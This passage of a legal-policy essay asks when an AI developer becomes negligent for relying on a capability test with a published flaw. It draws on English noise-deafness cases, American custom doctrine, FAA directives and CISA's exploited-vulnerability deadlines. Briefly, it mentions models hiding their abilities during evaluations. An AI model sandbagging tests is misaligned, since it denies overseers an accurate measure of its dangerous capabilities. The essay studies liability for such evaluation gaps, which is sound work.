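Mr Justice Mustill refined Stokes in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a claim by shipyard workers who had lost their hearing. He saw that Stokes left a gap between practices "without mishap" and practices that are "clearly bad". Noise had been deafening shipyard workers for generations, so leaving them unprotected had never been free of mishap, yet even the workers' lawyers didn't argue that it was negligent before the mid-1930s. Mustill filled the gap with a category of risks that an industry regards at the time as inescapable. An employer isn't liable for those until a change in knowledge, technology or social attitudes means he can and should deal with them. The employer must keep up to date, but a court should be "slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow".

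Some evaluation flaws probably belong in that middle group for now. When models hide their abilities during tests and nobody can reliably detect this, Mustill's reasoning would excuse a developer for not fixing its test, but not necessarily for releasing the model without extra safeguards.

Mustill had to decide when the shipyards' inaction became negligent, and he chose 1963. That year the Ministry of Labour published the pamphlet *Noise and the Worker*, and adequate ear protection was already on sale. After that pamphlet, he said, there was "no excuse for ignorance". He thought 1951 too early, because an effective earplug had only just reached the British market and few people had noticed, and 1973 too late, because employers had by then known of the problem and of several remedies for years. Judges still cite 1963, most recently in *Abbott and Others v MoD* (Judiciary of England and Wales,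 2026), which concerns hearing loss among former members of the armed forces.

He was careful not to assume that employers had read everything a claimant's lawyers could later find. He pointed out that documents that look damning in a courtroom were once part of "a flood of print" on every aspect of industrial life. AI developers also face a large volume of evaluation research, although they have better tools for searching it than those employers had.

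### Baker v Quantum Clothing

The fullest treatment of dates came from a case about the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. Mrs Baker started work in one in 1971, aged 15, and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels. The noise slightly damaged her hearing, and the trial judge valued the injury at £5,000. Much more money depended on the ruling, because the textile industry apparently faced more than 4,000 such claims, according to Thompsons' *Textile “low level” deafness test cases*.

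The dispute was about noise between 85 and 90 decibels. The gap is bigger than it sounds, since every three decibels doubles the sound energy, so 90 decibels carries about three times the energy of 85. The main events, with the dates that the UK Supreme Court accepted, were these:

- 1972: The Department of Employment published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. It warned that the limit would not remove all risk, because some people are more susceptible than others.
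- 1975 and 1976: An international standard and then a British one gave methods for estimating how many workers would lose hearing at a given noise level.
- 1982: The European Commission proposed a limit of 85 decibels. Industry objected, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 1984.
- Early 1983: Two large employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood that noise below 90 decibels would damage some of their workers and that they ought to act. This was their date of knowledge.
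- January 1985: Their two-year response period ended, and they became liable to any worker whom they left unprotected and whose hearing suffered.
- 1986: European governments agreed on a milder directive, under which employers had to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels.
- 1988: The directive's terms became generally known through a British consultation that closed on 30 June. This was the average employer's date of knowledge.
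- 1 January 1990: The average employer's response period ended, on the day that the new regulations came into force.

The court treated Mrs Baker's employer as average, so she lost. Woods (2011) concluded in *Case Comment* that the ruling effectively ended claims over noise at these levels between 1978 and 1990, although people who had worked for the two better-informed companies could still rely on the earlier date.

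In *Baker*, the average employer could rely on official guidance until 1988, when it learned that it could no longer treat the risk as acceptable. The case did not give employers 16 years to notice a publication, because the 1972 code itself disclosed the risk. Lord Clarke, who dissented, observed that the science had scarcely changed since 1970. An AI developer could argue that it relied on official guidance only if a public body had approved the test it was using, and even then not always. Lord Dyson, in the majority, said that a code may be no defence if lobbying has weakened it, if it comes from a field where everyone has been apathetic, or if it has fallen behind the science.

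### Two years or nine months

The judges also disagreed about the response period. The table gives the dates on which liability in negligence would have begun.

| | Average employer | Better-informed employer |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, restored by the Supreme Court | 1 January 1990 | start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | late 1983 |
| Two dissenting justices | late 1970s | late 1970s |

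The trial judge had allowed employers two years, but the Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months. It thought the judge had included time for measuring noise and settling a policy, which employers should have done by the date of knowledge. The Supreme Court restored the two years. Lord Mance admitted there was little evidence on the point, but two years matched what courts had allowed in other cases and what legislators commonly allow for new safety rules. He also thought employers who kept within the code had no earlier duty to measure noise in quieter workshops.

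According to Mustill, a reasonable employer needs time to identify the problem, see that it can be solved, find a solution, evaluate it, decide on it, buy the ear protectors, persuade the men to wear them, test the system and bring it fully into effect. He thought nobody could say accurately how long this should take.

Most of those steps have a counterpart at an AI company, but they should go faster. The developer has to repeat the finding on its own model, choose a better test, find the computing power, run the test and decide what the new score means. It doesn't have to persuade a whole workforce to wear earplugs, as a shipyard would. Two years would also outlast several generations of models, and the developer could release all of them based on the flawed test. The knitting workers' injuries were slight and built up over decades, whereas a bad release could do its damage within days.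 Under the last part of the Stokes test, that is a reason to expect faster action. A few months looks more defensible than two years for most flaws, though a flaw that nobody knows how to fix could take longer.

A court could also set different dates for different precautions. Rebuilding a test may take months, but a developer may be able to add existing safeguards to a model, or hold back its release, within days. If the paper's evidence is strong and the possible harm is severe, a reasonable developer would take one of these steps while it reran the test.

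The period may also depend on how much work the company has already done. By mid-1984 Courtaulds had surveyed its factories and knew which workshops had noise levels between 85 and 90 decibels. Lord Mance would have given it a later date of knowledge than the majority did, but would then have allowed it no more than nine months to finish the work. By the same reasoning, a developer that already has a better hacking test but isn't using it would get very little time.

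### Why two judges dissented

The Supreme Court split three to two, and the dissent is strong. Lord Kerr, with whom Lord Clarke agreed, wrote that the 1972 code, which the government had called a blueprint for action, was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction". He also pointed to a contradiction in the employers' defence. They relied on the code, so a court had to assume that they had read it, and anyone who read it would have learned that 90 decibels was not safe for everyone.

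According to Kerr, an employer could estimate from 1976 what share of its workforce would lose hearing. The trial judge had done the calculation himself without difficulty. The judge had also found that cost was never a good reason for refusing to offer ear protection at noise levels below 90 decibels, and nobody had challenged that finding. Kerr didn't accept that an employer could ignore some of its workers because they were a susceptible minority.

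Kerr was particularly critical of the expert evidence. An engineer had testified that he always advised employers to work to 90 decibels, but he agreed that this was advice on how to comply with the code. Kerr thought the right question was how to avoid foreseeable injury. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by checking whether a test follows the company's published procedure and never asking whether it would catch a dangerous model.

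The majority's best reply was that the statistics gave no reason to act at one noise level and not at the next. Lord Mance gave the example of 60-year-olds who had been exposed to the noise for 40 years. The British Standard's tables implied that the proportion with a given degree of hearing loss rose by about 6 percentage points at 86 decibels, 5 at 85 and 4 at 84. Lord Saville added that the dissenting view relied too much on hindsight.

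Both sides have a point, but Kerr's argument seems stronger for AI. A paper on weak elicitation won't specify how large an error is tolerable either, but developers often set their own threshold in advance, as in the imaginary company's rule about solving 50 of the 100 tasks. If the paper shows that the true score could easily be above 50, the developer can't say it had no way of knowing when to act.

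### The best-informed company goes first

Under the rule on greater-than-average knowledge, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly became liable five years before their competitors. Judge Inglis, who tried the case, accepted that this was "not attractive", since it left firms with safety departments and medical officers worse off than firms that "wallow in relative ignorance". He thought it inevitable under a test that depends on what each employer understood.

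The judges in *Baker* required more than vague awareness before giving an employer an earlier date. A risk manager in the group that employed Mrs Baker had heard about the 1982 proposal and the debate over it. The Court of Appeal thought this was enough to treat the company like Courtaulds, but the UK Supreme Court disagreed. The smallest defendant, Guy Warwick, had fewer than 400 employees, and nobody there seems to have known about the code. It still got the same date as the average employer. The rule therefore gives an earlier date to employers who knew more than average, but no extra time to those who knew less.

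The injured person also has to prove the extra knowledge. In *Briggs v RHM*, a claimant relied on the rule, but the judge had no evidence that the defendants knew more than others, "let alone from what date". Against an AI developer, the evidence would be internal messages, or records showing that its staff had repeated the published experiment. It probably wouldn't help the company to show that its chief executive never heard about the flaw. Gowling WLG's *Ignorance of senior managers is not always bliss* describes a case where a court held that a manufacturer, Howmet, knew that a safety device on one of its tanks was unreliable. Howmet lost its negligence claim over a fire because it had carried on with its own precautions, and the court found that the device's failure wasn't the effective cause. A developer that knows a test it bought is faulty might have similar trouble blaming the supplier.

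Lord Mance thought the rule was unfair, at least on these facts. He accepted that a company should do more if its extra effort produces new knowledge. But Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had the same public information as everyone else and had merely taken a stricter view of it. He said that the trial judge had in effect blamed them for ploughing a lone furrow "but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Dyson answered that the two companies had looked into the problem, concluded that the official limit was no longer good enough, and so had to act on it. No majority supported Lord Mance on this point, and the trial judge's dates stood.

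The disagreement matters a lot for a published flaw, because every developer can read the same paper. Suppose one developer reruns the hacking test with twenty attempts per task and its model's score goes from 38 to 61. Both judges would expect that developer to act before its rivals, because it has learned something new. Suppose another developer runs no tests, but its safety team writes in a memo that the paper is right and the old score is worthless. Mance would probably give that company the ordinary date, while Dyson would probably bring the date forward. Dyson's answer seems better, because the people the model puts at risk are no safer if the company reached its conclusion by reading rather than by experiment. It would also be odd to let a company rely on an average opinion that it had rejected.

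The rule penalises a company for failing to act on what it has learned, so Courtaulds could have avoided liability by handing out ear protectors. But if two companies both do nothing, the one that did the research owes compensation and the other may not. The complaint that the rule punishes learning is justified to that extent, but we would need evidence to know whether the rule would lead developers to look for fewer flaws.

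### Whether there is an average frontier developer

The decision in *Baker* depended on differences between employers. Some knitting firms belonged to large groups with medical staff, and others barely knew that noise was an issue. The frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, are much more alike. They employ evaluation specialists, who presumably read most of the same papers. If all of them learn of a flaw within a month, none has greater than average knowledge, and the average date of knowledge falls within that month. *Crawford* wouldn't help them much either, because their evaluation teams read research as part of the job, whereas an anaesthetist has to fit reading around patients.

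It would not help a frontier developer if a court compared it with the whole AI industry, including the many small firms that adapt other companies' models. The average would fall, but the frontier developer would then be in the position of Courtaulds. It would have an early date of knowledge under either comparison, even if measurements show that developers are slow to act in practice.

The choice of comparison matters much more to the six-person company that adapts a model for hospitals. If a court grouped it with the frontier developers, it could be in breach before it had a realistic chance to hear of the flaw. The company should get more time because the standard of care takes account of the defendant's position, though Guy Warwick got no extra time for being small.

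Even if frontier developers all know about a flaw, they may all keep using the test. Each could quote Mustill and say that delaying its release while the others went ahead would have been "ploughing a lone furrow". That argument is weaker for five companies than for thousands of factories. When thousands of employers tolerate a risk, many of them have presumably considered it and reached the same view, whereas five competitors may tolerate it only because none wants to be the first to delay.

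## The view that industry practice should set the duty

Suppose five frontier developers read the paper on hacking tests in March. One of them starts giving its models twenty attempts per task in May, and by December four of the five do. If industry practice sets the duty, the fifth company becomes careless only towards the end of the year, once most of its competitors test this way.

American negligence law already accepts a weak form of this view, in which an industry's ordinary practice, which lawyers call custom, is evidence of what reasonable care requires. The dispute is over the strong form, in which a developer that follows custom can't be negligent.

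### The case for custom

A judge sees one accident, years later, and relies on experts hired by the two sides. A developer knows how much computing time better elicitation takes, how often it raises a false alarm, and what other safety work the same staff could have done. If most developers with that knowledge decline a precaution, perhaps it isn't worth taking.

Developers can also plan around custom more easily than around a jury's opinion three years from now. Custom helps protect them from acting on papers that are wrong. In the earlier example, the $300,000 rerun was worth the money only if the developer was at least about 74% confident in the paper. A developer can easily learn whether other evaluation teams believe a paper by watching whether they act on it, but this stops working if every team is waiting for the others.

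The law professor Richard Epstein is probably the best-known defender of custom, and in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* (2008) he still defended it across a wide range of tort and contract disputes. William Landes and Richard Posner make an economic argument for custom, which Hemel (2016) summarises in *Tort Law as a Public Good*. They argue that if a safety device costs much less than the losses it prevents, customers will pay extra for it and firms will profit by installing it. They therefore found it "impossible to understand" why such a device wouldn't already be customary.

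But Posner, as a federal judge, accepted a limit to the argument. In *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), he wrote that the rule against a custom defence is "obviously sound" when the victims are strangers to the industry. Customers can take their business elsewhere or demand a lower price, but strangers can't. The hospital in the running example never bought the model, so the market gives the developer little reason to protect it. The best economic argument for custom therefore applies to a developer's customers but not to the people whom criminals attack with its model.

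### Doctors

English law gives professional practice its greatest weight in medical cases. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which causes a seizure. The hospital had used neither a muscle relaxant nor firm restraint, and doctors disagreed about whether it should have. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

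This rule protects defendants more than ordinary custom does because the responsible body can be a minority. If courts applied it to AI developers, a few respected evaluation teams that still defended single-attempt tests might be enough to protect every company that used those tests.

The House of Lords limited deference to professional opinion in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his windpipe beforehand. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court can reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected courts to do this rarely, and the claim failed.

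A defence of single-attempt tests could be one of the rare cases. An expert would have to explain why one attempt is a fair measure when a criminal who pays for access can make twenty. Saying that everyone tests this way wouldn't explain it, but the expert might be able to show, for instance, that the company's monitoring reliably cuts off users who keep trying.

American courts are also unlikely to treat AI developers like doctors. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that AI engineers don't belong to a licensed, self-regulating profession. A doctor who follows a bad practice may have to answer to a licensing board as well as a court, but no such board oversees people who design hacking tests.

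### Tugs without working radios

The main American authority against the custom defence arose from the loss of two coal barges in a storm. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that part of the coast. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, and on 10 March the last barge in each tow sank, though the crews survived.

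A government station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs with three loaded barges had left Virginia on the same afternoon, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater. The three masters from those tugs who testified had all received radio forecasts. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had brought their own radios aboard, but neither set worked properly. The master of the *Montrose*, whose set was home-made, admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts.

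In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tug owner liable because of custom. Captain Powell, a witness for the tugs, had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal.

The appeal court also held the owner liable, but for nearly the opposite reason. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, found "no custom at all", because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the others left it to their crews. He decided that the lack of a custom did not excuse the owner. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

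The two judges disagreed about the facts less than it seems. Most tugs probably had a radio aboard, but most owners hadn't provided it, so whether radios were customary depends on whether one counts tugs or owners. According to Hemel, Epstein (1992) argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* that Hand had misread the facts and written "a populist manifesto". If Epstein was right, following custom would have given the right answer in the most famous case against relying on it. But the 90% figure in Coxe's opinion comes from one captain's testimony and doesn't show how many of the sets worked.

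The same confusion could easily arise in AI. A company's researchers might routinely try twenty attempts per task out of curiosity, while its release rule still uses the single-attempt score. If every company worked this way, the better test would be common practice among researchers even though no company had adopted it for release decisions.

### An eye test for patients under 40

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied Hand's reasoning to medicine. Barbara Helling had seen her ophthalmologists for years about trouble with her contact lenses before they tested her eye pressure. By then she was 32, and glaucoma had permanently damaged her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington quoted Hand and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple,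 cheap and harmless.

In 1975 Washington's legislature passed a statute that seemed meant to restore the professional standard, but the court that decided *Helling* read the statute narrowly four years later. Courts in other states have rarely followed *Helling* in medical cases.

Its critics have a point about costs. If each test cost $10, an invented price, finding one patient under 40 would cost $250,000, plus the cost of following up everyone the test wrongly flagged. That might still be worth paying to save someone's sight, but the court never did the calculation. A judge in an AI case could make the same mistake, because the court would see the one dangerous model that slipped through but not the many reruns that would have found nothing.

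The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry great weight with judges, takes a middle position in section 13 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Following custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury can find otherwise in either case. A developer using the old hacking test could therefore tell the jury that all its competitors used it too, and the hospital could answer that they had all read the paper.

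### Why a whole industry can lag

Hemel replies to Landes and Posner that a worthwhile device may fail to become customary because no single firm has enough reason to find out that it is worthwhile. Knowledge about safety is a public good. One firm can use it without leaving less for the others, and a firm that pays for it can't easily stop its rivals from copying it.

He illustrates this with invented numbers. A tug owner faces expected accident losses of 10. A radio costs 7 and will reduce those losses by either 9 or 1, with equal probability. For a further 2, the owner can find out which. If the owner has to pay for all accidents, these are the expected costs:

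| What the owner does | Study | Radio | Accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a radio without a study | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pays for a study, then installs a radio only if it is worth it | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 11 |

Suppose 100 tug owners have one tug each, and a study of whether radios are worth buying would cost 2. The findings are worth 1 to each owner, or 100 in total. The industry would benefit from the study, but no tug owner will pay for it. After an accident, however, a cargo owner suing for 1,000 will spend 2 on an expert, and the whole industry then learns the answer from the court's ruling. Hemel concedes that most cases settle, that juries often don't explain themselves, and that courts make mistakes.

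The argument is less helpful once a flaw is public. A research group that publishes a flaw has already paid for much of the study, so each developer only has to check how far the flaw affects its own model. Hemel also makes an exception for industries with one or a handful of firms, which may have enough at stake to pay for research themselves. In his example, even an owner of three tugs would buy the study, because it would be worth 3 and cost 2. A frontier developer is more like the owner of a large fleet. Hemel's model therefore explains why flaws go undiscovered better than it explains why developers would ignore published ones.

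Posner's point about strangers probably explains more. The developer pays for the rerun and for any delay to its release, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on outsiders such as the hospital, so industry custom will reflect the developers' expenses much more than the hospital's losses.

Rothman (2008), in *Why Custom Cannot Save Copyright's Fair Use Defense*, made a related argument against Epstein about intellectual property. Rothman argued that unequal bargaining power and a lack of repeat dealings produce poor customs in that field. Rothman would give a custom weight only if it developed in a representative way, was meant to promote good conduct and not just to avoid lawsuits, and applied to people whose interests had been represented. A court would also have to consider what would happen if everyone adopted the custom. Hospitals have no say in how AI companies test their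 models, so the customs of capability testing would fail at least one of these conditions.

Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein raised a different objection in *Torts and Innovation* (2008), arguing that deference to custom penalises innovation. A firm that uses a familiar precaution can point to its competitors, while a firm that invents a better one has to persuade the court without that support. If a developer replaces a flawed hacking test with one that nobody else uses, and the new test misses a dangerous model, the hospital's lawyer will ask why the developer abandoned the industry's test.

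Defenders of custom have two reasonable replies. First, Section 13 counts a departure from custom against a defendant only if it increases risk, so a developer has little reason to fear switching to a new test that it can show is better. Second, customs do improve without judges. If Powell was right, most tugs had radios by 1928. But a radio protected the tug and its paying customers, whereas a better hacking test mostly protects other people, so there is less reason to expect it to spread the same way.

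### What courts have done with industry standards

Hurwitz and Lu studied how American courts treat industry standards. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", checked the results by hand, and found 107 relevant cases. They used ChatGPT to look for further patterns and write a first draft of the analysis, which they then revised.

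They found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply is rarely enough for liability by itself. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia treated international standards as one factor for the jury. Pennsylvania goes further and excludes evidence of compliance from strict-liability cases about defective designs, on the ground that it concerns the manufacturer's conduct and not the product. Courts have, however, generally refused to award punitive damages when the defendant met the relevant standards.

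Hurwitz and Lu note that a company's departure from its own safety practice can also be evidence of negligence if it increases risk. The imaginary developer has a rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks. If its staff reran the test, found that the model solved 61, and released it with only the ordinary safeguards, the developer would gain little by showing that its competitors had no such rule.

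"Almost never" may understate how much compliance helps. The sample is incomplete and includes only reported decisions in which somebody thought the standard was worth arguing about. People with weak claims against compliant companies may have settled cheaply or never sued. The article also needs checking in places, since it attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's opinion, which doesn't contain it. But its main finding agrees with section 13 and is probably right.

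The survey covers two cases about standards published after the event. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard from 1975 couldn't by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. So a later standard can help show what a company could have done, but it is weak evidence of what the company should have known.

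Suppose a paper exposes the flaw in March, a developer releases its model in June, and the industry adopts a better test in September. The September standard would help the hospital prove that better testing was possible in June. The hospital would rely on the March paper to prove that the developer should have known it needed better testing. If the developer had released the model in February, the hospital would have no such paper.

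Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter lawsuits first as evidence. Experts will cite them to explain what competent testing looks like, and lawyers will use them to argue about which precautions were feasible. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will soon treat the standards as defining the duty or as a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. Older standards, such as those for car safety, drew on decades of accidents, while AI standards are arriving before there is much experience to learn from.

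### Safe harbours

Legislatures can give industry standards more force than courts do. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, discusses one way to do this in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Companies, or a public or private standards body without regulatory powers, would set best practices for security and risk. A company that met them would have an "effective safe harbor from liability", and one that preferred its own methods could still sell its products and rely on insurance.

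Ball presents letting industry practice set the duty as one of two plausible compromises between developers and people who want more liability. The other is a central regulator whose approval would limit or remove liability. He worries that courts would gradually erode any protection, as they have with other limits on liability. He also thinks liability does little to make companies guard against the worst outcomes, because managers tend to disregard such risks.

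California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. An early version would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

Existing statutes differ in how much they protect manufacturers that comply with federal requirements. Hurwitz and Lu describe a Michigan law that presumes a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a relevant federal safety standard, a presumption the injured person can rebut. Another Michigan law, since repealed, protected makers of federally approved drugs almost completely. Texas has a presumption for vehicles that meet federal safety standards, but in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) the plaintiffs could rebut it with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public.

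The Texas version would suit AI testing best. A published flaw in a standard hacking test is evidence that the standard is inadequate, so the paper could help the hospital defeat the presumption. Under a conclusive safe harbour like the old Michigan drug law, the paper would have no effect on liability until somebody revised the list of approved tests. Developers would also have a reason to oppose the revision, since the old test would be cheaper and protect them just as well. The testing standards could also come from the companies they protect, whereas the noise code that helped the knitting employers in *Baker* came from a government department.

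A safe harbour could avoid some of this by protecting only developers who investigate credible published flaws. Developers would still have a rule they could plan around, but they couldn't keep using a discredited test just because it was on the list.

### Custom among five companies

Hurwitz and Lu ask what "industry practice" means when a small number of firms may set it. The answer depends partly on how broadly one describes the practice. If all five frontier developers run hacking tests before release, testing is customary. But if two allow twenty attempts per task, two allow five and one allows a single attempt, there is no custom about the number of attempts. The company that allows one will say that it tested for hacking, as everyone does, and the hospital will say that the other four developers tested more thoroughly.

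Hand and McNair would probably treat this company differently. Only some tug owners used radios, and Hand thought a court could say that they "were right, and the others too slack". McNair's test in *Bolam* protects a defendant if some responsible experts support its method, even if others disagree. Hand's approach seems better for capability tests, since the companies that allow more attempts have shown that it can be done. But courts shouldn't apply it automatically. One company might allow twenty attempts because it sells to riskier customers, and a competitor with stricter access controls might reasonably need fewer.

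In an industry of five companies, each can also influence the custom that a court would judge it by, whereas a single tug owner could do little to change what was normal along the whole coast. If three of the five don't adopt the better test, it never becomes general practice. This can happen without a secret agreement, because each company saves $300,000 by waiting and none is in breach while the others wait too.

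A court should give much more weight to competitors' adopting a fix than to their not adopting it. If three companies each spend $300,000 on a better test, they presumably believe the paper and think the fix is worth the price, so a fourth will find it hard to argue that the finding is doubtful. If no company spends the money, they may all have found a mistake in the paper, or they may all be waiting for someone else to go first.

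## The view that a public authority should declare the flaw and set the deadline

On this view, if five developers are each waiting for another to go first, a public authority should end the wait. The authority would check the published finding, name the affected developers and set a date by which they must act. Until then, no developer would have a duty to address the flaw.

Suppose the paper on hacking tests appears on 1 March. The authority repeats the experiment on several models and confirms that testing with one attempt per task understates hacking ability. On 10 April it sends an order to every developer that released a model based on a single-attempt score. By 10 June, each must either retest with at least twenty attempts per task or add the safeguards that its own rules reserve for dangerous models.

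A developer would then have much less reason to fear spending $300,000 because of a paper that turns out to be wrong. Courts wouldn't have to reconstruct when a reasonable company would have heard of the flaw, as they did for the knitting factories. The six-person company that adapts someone else's model would get a letter and wouldn't have to follow the research. All five frontier developers would have to pay for a retest, so none would fall behind the others by paying.

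This approach leaves people at risk while the authority decides, and unprotected from any flaw it overlooks or wrongly dismisses. Aviation and computer security have both used official triggers for years, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

### Airworthiness directives

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive. eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the government's online text of part 39 of the aviation regulations, sets out the process:

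1. The FAA finds that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance, and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design.
2. It publishes the directive in the Federal Register as a legally enforceable rule. The directive identifies the products it covers, and an owner can't escape by modifying one of them.
3. The directive specifies inspections, operating limits and repairs, and the time allowed for them.
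4. Anyone may propose a different method or a different compliance time that would provide an acceptable level of safety. They may use it only if the responsible FAA manager approves.
5. Anyone who operates a product that doesn't meet the directive is in violation, and commits a new violation with every flight.

Letting the authority approve alternatives would be useful in AI. A developer ordered to test with twenty attempts per task might show that its monitoring cuts off any user after three, and ask to test with three. The authority would judge that argument before the release, rather than leaving it to a jury after a break-in.

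An evaluation flaw is more like an inadequate inspection than an unsafe aircraft part, and the FAA has dealt with both. In August 2016 a fatigue crack caused a fan blade to break off an engine on a Southwest Airlines flight. A year later the FAA proposed ultrasonic inspections, which can find cracks that the eye misses, for certain blades in that engine model. It was still working on the final rule in April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest flight and a passenger died. Three days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines 20 days to inspect the most heavily used blades.

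The agency worked for more than a year and a half without finishing a rule on the engine, then issued one in three days. An AI authority without emergency powers would probably be similarly slow. One with emergency powers could act quickly, but the engine case suggests it might need an accident first.

The FAA also knows which aircraft share a faulty part, because it approves each aircraft design. No AI authority has this advantage yet, so one that wanted to name every model released on a single-attempt score would first have to find out how each developer had tested. Part 39 binds whoever operates the aircraft, even if the manufacturer caused the problem. A similar rule for AI would reach most frontier developers, because they run their own models, but for a model that anyone can download it would also bind thousands of companies that had nothing to do with the test.

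### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

A closer model in some ways is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started it in November 2021 under a directive to federal agencies, CISA's *BOD 22-01*. A flaw had to meet three conditions to get on the list:

- It had a number in the standard international register of software vulnerabilities.
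- There was reliable evidence that somebody had exploited it in the wild. A demonstration in a laboratory didn't count.
- There was a clear remedy, such as an update from the software's maker.

When a news outlet or an academic paper reported an attack, CISA's analysts traced the report to its original source before acting on it. If they weren't fully satisfied, they left the flaw out of the catalogue and kept a note of it. Once they had the evidence, they aimed to update the catalogue within 24 hours.

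After a flaw was listed, agencies by default had two weeks to fix it if it was registered in 2021 or later and six months if it was older. CISA could shorten these periods for grave risks. An agency that couldn't fix the flaw in time had to take the affected system off its network, and CISA gave no waivers.

Under these conditions, an official trigger can be very selective. According to CISA, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all registered vulnerabilities. But even a fast official process could be late for that small group, because attackers were using 42% of them on the day of disclosure and half within two days.

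Two of the three conditions would need to change for AI. Requiring evidence of exploitation would mean waiting until criminals had misused a model that had passed the flawed test, which retesting is supposed to prevent. Independent replication of the finding would be a better condition. Requiring a clear remedy would leave out flaws that nobody knows how to fix, such as tests failing to detect when models hide their abilities. CISA's rule about disconnecting systems suggests a solution, since a developer that can't fix its test can still add safeguards or postpone the release.

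#### Did the deadlines work?

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security company Bitsight, used internet scans to measure how fast more than a million organisations fixed flaws. The median repair time was 174 days for flaws in the catalog and 621 days for others.

Much of that gap probably has other causes. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, the highest grade of severity, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference to the speed of repair. Organisations also have a good reason to hurry when attackers are using a flaw, whether or not an agency has listed it.

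The comparison between federal agencies and everyone else is more useful, because everyone could read the catalogue but only the agencies had to meet its deadlines. Edwards found that agencies were 63% more likely to fix a listed flaw by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. This doesn't prove that the order caused the difference, since agencies may have been faster already. The scans also missed most software that doesn't face the internet. But the comparison is some evidence that a binding deadline gets more flaws fixed on time than a public warning alone.

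It is also evidence that binding deadlines are often missed. Agencies failed to fix nearly half of those critical flaws on time, and organisations overall fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the deadline. The directive required agencies to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, didn't penalise late agencies.

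More recent figures are worse. The security company Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 data breach report, says organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. The number of flaws has kept growing, and a longer list is less useful for setting priorities.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) describes research which found that software vendors fix flaws faster when an authoritative body, such as a national emergency response team, discloses them. AI developers might likewise fix a broken hacking test faster if a government institute, and not just a small research group, told them about it.

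#### Three days

In June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which revokes the 2021 directive, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The catalogue remains in use, but listing alone no longer determines the deadline. CISA (2026) now has agencies consider four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies may delay fixing lower-risk flaws.

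If all four factors point to high risk, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to adopt this timetable, but CISA was already setting deadlines of a few days before then. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported one such order on a Tuesday in October.

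The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also worries that people will treat them as a schedule for every organisation, although the directive binds only civilian executive-branch agencies. CISA has encouraged this to some extent. One of its officials told AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, that most CISA directives can serve as best practice for others.

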